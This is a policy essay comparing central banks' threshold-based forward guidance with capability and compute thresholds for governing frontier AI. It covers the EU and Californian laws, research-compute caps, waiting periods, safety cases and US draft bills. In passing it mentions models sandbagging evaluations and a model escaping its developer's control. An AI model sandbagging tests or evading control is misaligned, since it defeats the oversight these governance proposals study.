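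The Bank of England reported surveys in which 75 to 90 per cent of companies could pick out its guidance from a list, and almost half expected low rates to last longer because of it. Only about a fifth of households could identify it, and 79 per cent said it would not change what they did. The company surveys were voluntary, so they may have attracted people who already followed the Bank closely. Weale, who had been on the committee that issued the guidance, and Wieladek found in *What are the Macroeconomic Effects of State-Dependent Forward Guidance?* that it raised output and prices slightly.

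None of this tests whether a threshold works better than a date when the economy surprises everyone. Boneva, Harrison and Waldron (2015), in *Threshold-based forward guidance*, examined that in a mathematical model of an economy in a deep recession with interest rates already at their minimum. The central bank tries to minimise the expected value of

Σ βᵗ(πₜ² + λyₜ²),

where πₜ is the distance of inflation from its target in quarter t, yₜ is the output gap, λ is the weight on output and β, just below 1, gives slightly less weight to later quarters. Squaring makes large misses much worse than small ones. The researchers compared each policy with an ideal one, in which the bank can bind itself completely to the best possible plan:

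| Policy | Expected loss (ideal = 1) |
|---|---|
| Best threshold for inflation | 1.5 |
| Best threshold for the output gap | 1.6 |
| Best promise with a fixed date | 4.0 |
| No promise | 4.1 |

The date does badly because it provides the same stimulus whatever happens. If the economy recovers early, rates stay low for too long, and if the recession drags on, the promise expires too soon. A threshold adjusts by itself, because a weaker economy takes longer to reach it. The promise is also easier to keep, because a threshold releases the bank at about the time it would want to raise rates, whereas a bank tied to a date has a strong reason to break its word when the recovery comes early. *Uncertain forward guidance*, a related study by Haberis, Harrison and Waldron, found that promising to wait even longer may have no further effect if the temptation to break the promise is strong enough.

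In the model, a threshold set exactly at the inflation target worked barely better than no promise, because it seldom required the bank to do anything it would not have done anyway. The bank also had to specify whether it would raise rates before inflation could pass the threshold or wait until it had, because the two promises have different effects even when the threshold is the same. Similarly, an AI developer that promises safeguards "at" an index score of 165 has not said whether they are due before any model reaches 165 or only after one has.

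Boneva and colleagues warn that they did not evaluate the actual policies of the Fed or the Bank of England. Their model assumes that everyone believes the promise, and the size of the advantage depends on this assumption.

### The Fed's 2020 guidance and the late rises of 2022

In September 2020, the Fed again promised to keep its rate near zero until the economy met certain conditions, but it gave no figure for unemployment. It would wait until the labour market had reached what it judged to be maximum employment, and until inflation had risen to 2 per cent and was on course to exceed it moderately for some time. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reported that after the Fed revised its strategy that year, market participants came to expect higher inflation and lower unemployment at the time of the next rate rise.

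Under the 2012 rule, the Fed was free to raise rates once any one condition failed. Under the 2020 promise, it had to wait until the economy met both conditions, so the slower one determined the date, as with the pandemic bonds.

The difference mattered in 2021. Inflation passed 2 per cent that spring and kept climbing, but in December the Fed still judged that the economy was short of maximum employment. It first raised its rate in March 2022, after consumer prices had risen by 7.9 per cent in a year. The economists Gauti Eggertsson and Donald Kohn, a former vice chair of the Fed, later argued that the guidance had contributed to the delay. Defenders of the Fed reply that its main mistake was expecting inflation to fade by itself, so it would probably have waited even without the guidance. The European Central Bank, which had given different guidance, did not raise its rates until July 2022.

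Both explanations are probably partly right. A wrong forecast made officials want to wait, and the promise made it harder for them to change course as the evidence came in. The 2012 thresholds would have freed the Fed to act in early 2021, when unemployment fell below 6.5 per cent, but would not have required it to. The old inflation condition would have been less useful because it relied on the Fed's own projections, and in June 2021 the Fed projected inflation of only 2.1 per cent for 2022. That safeguard would have failed for the reason the Bank of England had given in 2013.

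### When the official statistic fails

The Bank of England chose its unemployment figure partly because the data were reliable. They came from the Labour Force Survey, in which the Office for National Statistics interviews a sample of households. By 2023 only about 17 per cent of the households it approached were taking part. That October the office suspended the survey's estimates and published substitutes based on tax and benefit records. It resumed the survey's estimates in February 2024 with a warning about their quality.

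If the number of respondents halves, a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points grows to about 0.42 (0.3 × √2). People who refuse to answer may also be more or less likely to have jobs than those who agree, which would bias the estimate in a way that a larger sample would not fix. If the 7 per cent rule had still been in force, the Bank would have had to decide whether the substitute figures counted.

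On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a total of 258,000. Within hours, President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, alleging without evidence that she had manipulated the numbers. Such revisions are normal because some employers report late. Former commissioners pointed out that career staff compile the estimates and that the commissioner sees them only when they are final. The dismissal does not show that anyone has altered a figure since, but it gave later commissioners a reason to fear publishing bad news, which makes favourable figures harder for the public to trust.

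A government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 prevented the bureau from surveying households about their work in October, so it never published an unemployment rate for that month. This was the first gap in a monthly series that began in 1948. The rate was 4.4 per cent in September and 4.6 per cent in November. If a promise had depended on a threshold of 4.5 per cent, nobody could have established whether unemployment passed it in October or November. A fallback clause would have to cover a single missing month as well as the end of a series.

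Statistics agencies have permanent staff and a legal duty to publish, yet both of these series failed within about two years. METR's five months without an update suggest that publishers of AI metrics are more fragile. They are safer in that no president can dismiss the head of METR or Epoch AI, but a developer can withdraw access or funding, which could have a similar effect.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

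The Fed could affect unemployment by changing interest rates, but it could not affect how the bureau measured it, and no household gained anything by misreporting its work to move the rate. The unemployment thresholds are therefore good evidence about measurement drift and forecasting errors, but almost no evidence about gaming, which we should expect from AI developers under Goodhart's law. A developer chooses which model to submit and on what settings, and that one model produces the whole score.

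Another difference is that the central banks promised to leave rates alone until a number was reached, whereas an AI developer usually promises to do something expensive, such as adding safeguards, once it is. If the unemployment figure had gone missing in 2013, rates would have stayed low as promised, but a developer whose capability score goes missing carries on selling its model without the safeguards. Pachocki's proposal is closer to the Fed's promise, since companies would hold back at a limit until their methods of monitoring AI had reached a milestone. A developer would then have to wait if the measurement were missing, so it would have a reason to help the publisher produce it.

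Discretion also has different effects in monetary policy and AI policy. Because reaching 6.5 per cent unemployment did not oblige the Fed to raise rates, it could keep them low for longer than it had promised, and it did. The same wording in an AI policy would let a developer do nothing after reaching the threshold. A commitment could instead let a developer add safeguards before its model reaches the threshold but require an outside body's agreement to postpone them afterwards.

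The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England each replaced their unemployment threshold shortly before unemployment fell below it. This did little harm, because people who had borrowed expecting rates to stay low got at least what the bank had promised. An AI developer that rewrote a capability threshold just before its next model reached it would more likely be escaping an obligation.

The knockouts are easier to copy. Several AI companies already have similar clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model, but the company usually judges for itself whether the clause applies. The Bank of England had a different committee judge one of its three knockouts, and that committee had to publish its reasoning. The Bank also reported after its monthly meetings whether any knockout applied, so the public could see how it was interpreting them before it invoked one.

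## Compute limits, waiting periods and evaluators' judgement as alternatives

Governments and companies can also try to do without capability scores. Some existing laws apply to a model based on the computing power used to train it. Newer proposals would cap the computing power a company spends on research, make it wait before using a new model to build the next one, or leave the decision to evaluators working inside the company. Several of these alternatives still need a capability score, usually to keep them up to date.

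### Training compute in European and Californian law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than its training compute implies. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include benchmark results, the model's size and its number of business users. Exceeding the compute threshold therefore triggers the duties automatically, while benchmark results are only evidence for the Commission to consider when it decides whether to designate a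 model.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a report on it, and one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. The report includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the system for years.

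A compute trigger has almost no delay, because a developer has to plan and pay for a large training run well ahead and so knows before it starts whether the model will cross the threshold. A model also can't sandbag on the amount of compute used to train it. But compute is only a rough indicator of what a model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using it as a first filter to identify models that warrant notification and closer testing, then choosing safeguards based on the test results.

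However, the developer counts the training compute, and outsiders can only estimate it. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. A developer can also move work out of the count. It can have a large model write training examples for a smaller one, and California's definition does not mention the operations the large model uses to write them. Or it can train a smaller model and let it use more compute when it answers, which makes the model more capable in use without adding to its training compute.

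### How a fixed compute line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the gain at about sixfold a year. If a capability takes C operations today, it takes C ÷ 6ᵗ operations after t years:

| Years from now | Operations needed for what takes 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

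At this rate, in about 15 months a model below the EU's threshold would match one at California's threshold today, which is ten times higher. The number of chips needed falls just as fast. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, running 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips and 100 days. A year later, about 4,800 chips could produce the same capability in the same time.

The sixfold figure is an average and may not hold for every developer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A small company may therefore need more than 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match this year's 10²⁶ model. That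 would slow the drift for small companies without stopping it.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as companies buy more chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would exempt models that are no longer remarkable, but it would also exempt efficient models that may be more dangerous than any the law originally covered. No single compute threshold can exclude the first group and still cover the second.

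The argument over a possible federal threshold shows how uncertain the compute figures are. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, about 100 times the threshold. Four days later Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than ten times the threshold.

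In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating its value. Even updating the value requires a measure of capability. To lower a compute line in step with efficiency, a regulator has to know how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and the sixfold estimate comes from benchmark scores. Any error in the scores would carry over into the updated line, but the regulator could spend months checking the scores, since no company's obligations would change overnight.

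### Claude models below California's line

Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier of capability when they came out. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Kaplan as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes training after the pretraining stage. California's law counts that training too, and the models remain below 10²⁶ operations with it included.

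These are not frontier models under SB 53, so releasing one does not by itself oblige Anthropic to publish the report the law requires for a frontier model. The company is almost certainly still subject to the law. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, noted that it is consistent with larger models such as Mythos and Fable having used more compute. One model above the law's compute threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, and a frontier developer with Anthropic's revenue must publish a safety framework.

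A company that had built only the smaller models would have no such duties, although some of those models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. This gap matters less for Anthropic, which publishes system cards anyway, than for a newcomer that builds capable models with less compute. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, which gives the state a way to close the gap. California could add a capability test alongside the compute threshold, as the EU did with Annex XIII.

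backslashN drew a more worrying conclusion for international agreements. Some proposals assume that inspectors can watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. If leading models need fewer operations than people thought, more clusters are large enough and some may escape monitoring.

### Caps on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting a company's research directly, by capping the share of its computing power that goes into making AI more capable. The proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that praised METR's time horizon. In the paper's illustration, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for such research, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for other research, which includes safety. The rest runs safeguards or stands idle. Under a cap, the company would move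 most of the 64 per cent to serving customers and safety work.

To make the cap checkable, each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used and the person or AI agent responsible. Because newer chips do more work per hour, it would convert the hours to a common unit. It would also classify each job by whether it could improve capabilities. It might publish the totals every two weeks, after an independent auditor had checked them.

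Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any detail. They think a year is probably too short to prevent the worst outcomes, so governments would have to use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

Because this cap does not depend on what any model can do, a company cannot evade it by making a model fail a test, but it can relabel its work. Almost any study of how models behave may also help to improve them, and Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define crisply. In the full version of their proposal, they single out misclassified jobs and computing power outside the company as ways to exceed the cap without an explicit lie. They would have each disclosure describe perhaps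 30 projects not classed as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to compute. If a company had mislabelled 5 per cent of that compute, the sample would contain at least one mislabelled project about 79 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰), though someone would still have to recognise it.

With stronger auditing, they think the error could stay near 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two fifths more than the cap allows. That would weaken the slowdown but not cancel it, since the uncapped company in their example uses 64 per cent.

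A cap set as a share of a company's computing power also rises as the company grows. If that computing power triples in a year, 15 per cent of the new total equals 45 per cent of the old one. Better methods also let researchers learn more from each experiment. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, avoids the first problem by suggesting a limit of 10 per cent of the compute a company had at the end of 2026, or none at all. But a limit based on a past date would leave a company that was small then with a small allowance, even after it had grown.

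An earlier proposal from the same group used a published score to correct such drift. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested that companies devote at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 per cent, to discourage them from using that compute for research worth keeping secret and to spare auditors from deciding what counts as safety research. Government would measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index plus some private tests, and adjust the minimums if progress was too fast or too slow. A misleading score would do limited harm in this role because the compute rules would stay in force while officials checked it. A company might win a looser allocation by sandbagging, but it could not escape the rules.

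### Waiting periods before a model works on its successor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to delay the use of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He called for independent evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He wanted "an extra year or two" to make models safe before they reached critical levels, but he did not want to halt training.

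*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the central clause. Under it, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future models, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

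Anthropic adopted a shorter wait as an experiment, covering the first 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Häggström, who thinks companies should stop altogether, could hardly find words for how inadequate he considered it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. It also reports that the six-week delay Anthropic announced that day applied to the pretraining of its next model and had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

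Two analyses estimate how much time these waits would gain. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, look at the arrival of superintelligence:

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
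|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland describes his figures as medians of wide distributions. He estimates that the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Even the 90-day wait falls well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted.

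Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Epoch AI's index rose by about 14 points a year before the latest acceleration. At that pace, a 14-day wait would leave a company using models about half a point behind its best, which is less than the measurement error in a single index score. A 60-day wait would leave it 2.3 points behind.

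Someone also has to decide which models must wait. A 60-day wait for models with "significantly greater" capabilities requires a measure of capability and a definition of "significantly". Suppose an agency requires a wait for any model at least 3 points above the best one in use, and the measured gap has a standard error of 2.1 points, as it would for two typical index scores. A model that is really 5 points better would appear less than 3 points better about one time in six, and its developer could then start using it immediately. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, so the error may be larger where precision matters most for this rule.

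The agency must also compare each new version with the best one that has completed a waiting period. If it compares each version only with the one before, a company can make five upgrades of 2 points each and never wait, although the final version is 10 points ahead of the original. If the comparison is instead with the original, which has completed its waiting period, the second upgrade is 4 points ahead and has to wait.

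A rule based on dates doesn't require a capability score. Lifland and colleagues suggested in August that companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. Westover proposes a six-month wait, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026. An auditor would need the date on which training ended and a record of which models the researchers used. At 14 points a year, nine months is a gap of about 10 points, so the nine-month rule would be far more restrictive than Amodei's.

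Under a nine-month waiting period, companies would argue about when training ends. A developer could declare a model finished and keep improving it during the wait. If any further training restarts the waiting period, the developer also has to wait nine months after correcting a security flaw, which discourages corrections. A reasonable compromise would let evaluators approve small safety changes without restarting the period. Auditors would still have to distinguish employees' use of a newer model for capabilities research from its use for permitted work, such as finding security holes, even though the same people and computers often do both.

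### Safety cases and embedded evaluators

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular model will not cause serious harm. In the version Westover examines, a company must convince outside auditors of its safety case before it deploys a model, and must halt development if the auditors are not convinced. A safety case can cover everything the earlier triggers leave out, including how strong the safeguards are, how the model behaves and what attackers could do with it.

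Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on what he calls "unprincipled judgements", while companies and investors pressed them to approve. He expects companies to carry on much as before, with a stamp of approval. Vague standards would also let auditors favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

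He also thinks the method takes effect too late. A company may develop dangerous training techniques long before it deploys anything, and thieves could steal them before auditors have a model to review. If the halt comes only when a model is nearly dangerous, governments may have too little time to coordinate. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave, such as trials of its hacking ability, so the public might know less about AI than it does now.

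The argument for relying on evaluators' judgement is that fixed thresholds become outdated. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, a 50 per cent score on FrontierMath or a 16-hour time horizon would each have needed revising within about a year or two, whereas a competent evaluator can take account of new evidence without waiting for a legislature. Lifland and colleagues accepted much of this in August. Their best guess at the ideal regime was a maximum level of risk enforced by independent assessors, for example a 1 per cent chance per month of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They placed it last in their order of adoption because it needs the most preparation. Westover agrees that risk assessment should guide the pace of AI, and argues only that governments should slow companies down by cruder means without waiting for the science to mature.

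A numerical risk limit still depends on judgement. A limit of 1 per cent a month allows a cumulative risk of about 11 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Because there are no past AI catastrophes to check estimates against, two honest assessors' estimates could differ by a factor of ten. If the company could choose between the assessors, it would choose the one with the lower estimate.

Embedded evaluators may reduce the disagreement by giving outsiders better evidence. Amodei compares them with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Embedded evaluators could examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, which would avoid the delay of testing only released models. Their access would also be useful for rules about research compute and waiting periods, which depend on internal records. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it allocates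 its compute.

Giving an evaluator access does not make its conclusion easy for others to check. After Anthropic redacted parts of the October assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table showed readers where the gaps were, but they still had to take much of the conclusion on trust.

Evaluators' standards can drift as well. An assessor who has approved five models with a certain level of unexplained risk will find it awkward to reject a sixth for the same reason. A published score could help even if it didn't trigger any commitments. Evaluators could be required to explain why their estimate of a model's risk had not changed when its score had jumped. Rules should also state what happens when evaluators cannot reach a conclusion, which may be the usual outcome for advanced models. This determines whether evaluators have to prove that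 a model is dangerous to stop it or the company has to prove that it is safe to proceed.

### What the American bills would require

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated to Congress would require the government to justify blocking a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) described the draft in October, after Politico obtained it. The government could block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and only if the harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge.

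This test concerns harm, so it does not go out of date when developers become more efficient or a benchmark saturates. But nobody can observe the harm in advance. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a $5 billion cyberattack. The possible damage is five times the $1 billion limit, but the expected damage is only $5 million. Unless the law specifies how likely the harm must be, the company and the government can each claim that the test supports their position. Applying the limit therefore takes as much judgement as assessing a safety case, even though the figure looks as definite as a benchmark score.

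Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised the procedure more than the number. Evaluators could certify themselves, and since the companies would pay them, they might compete to offer the least demanding audit. The judge would not have to defer to the evaluators or the Commerce Department, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model on sale. It also gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Hashim thought the draft had good provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research.

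Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports him saying that ideas such as pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Amodei's November outline went further than the draft. It would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through an administrative process with clear rules. The October draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei now wanted states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they had complied with the rules.

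Another draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would place government evaluators inside companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Those evaluators could test models before release, which Epoch AI and METR usually cannot do without permission. They would still need an agreed measure of growth. Epoch AI's index is slow to show a change of pace, and pretraining loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds.

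Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If the best models kept gaining 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they would gain 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A fixed score that Congress wrote into the law today would probably be obsolete by the day it took effect. A limit on the rate of growth would not have that problem, but companies could still make those 21 points of progress before it began.
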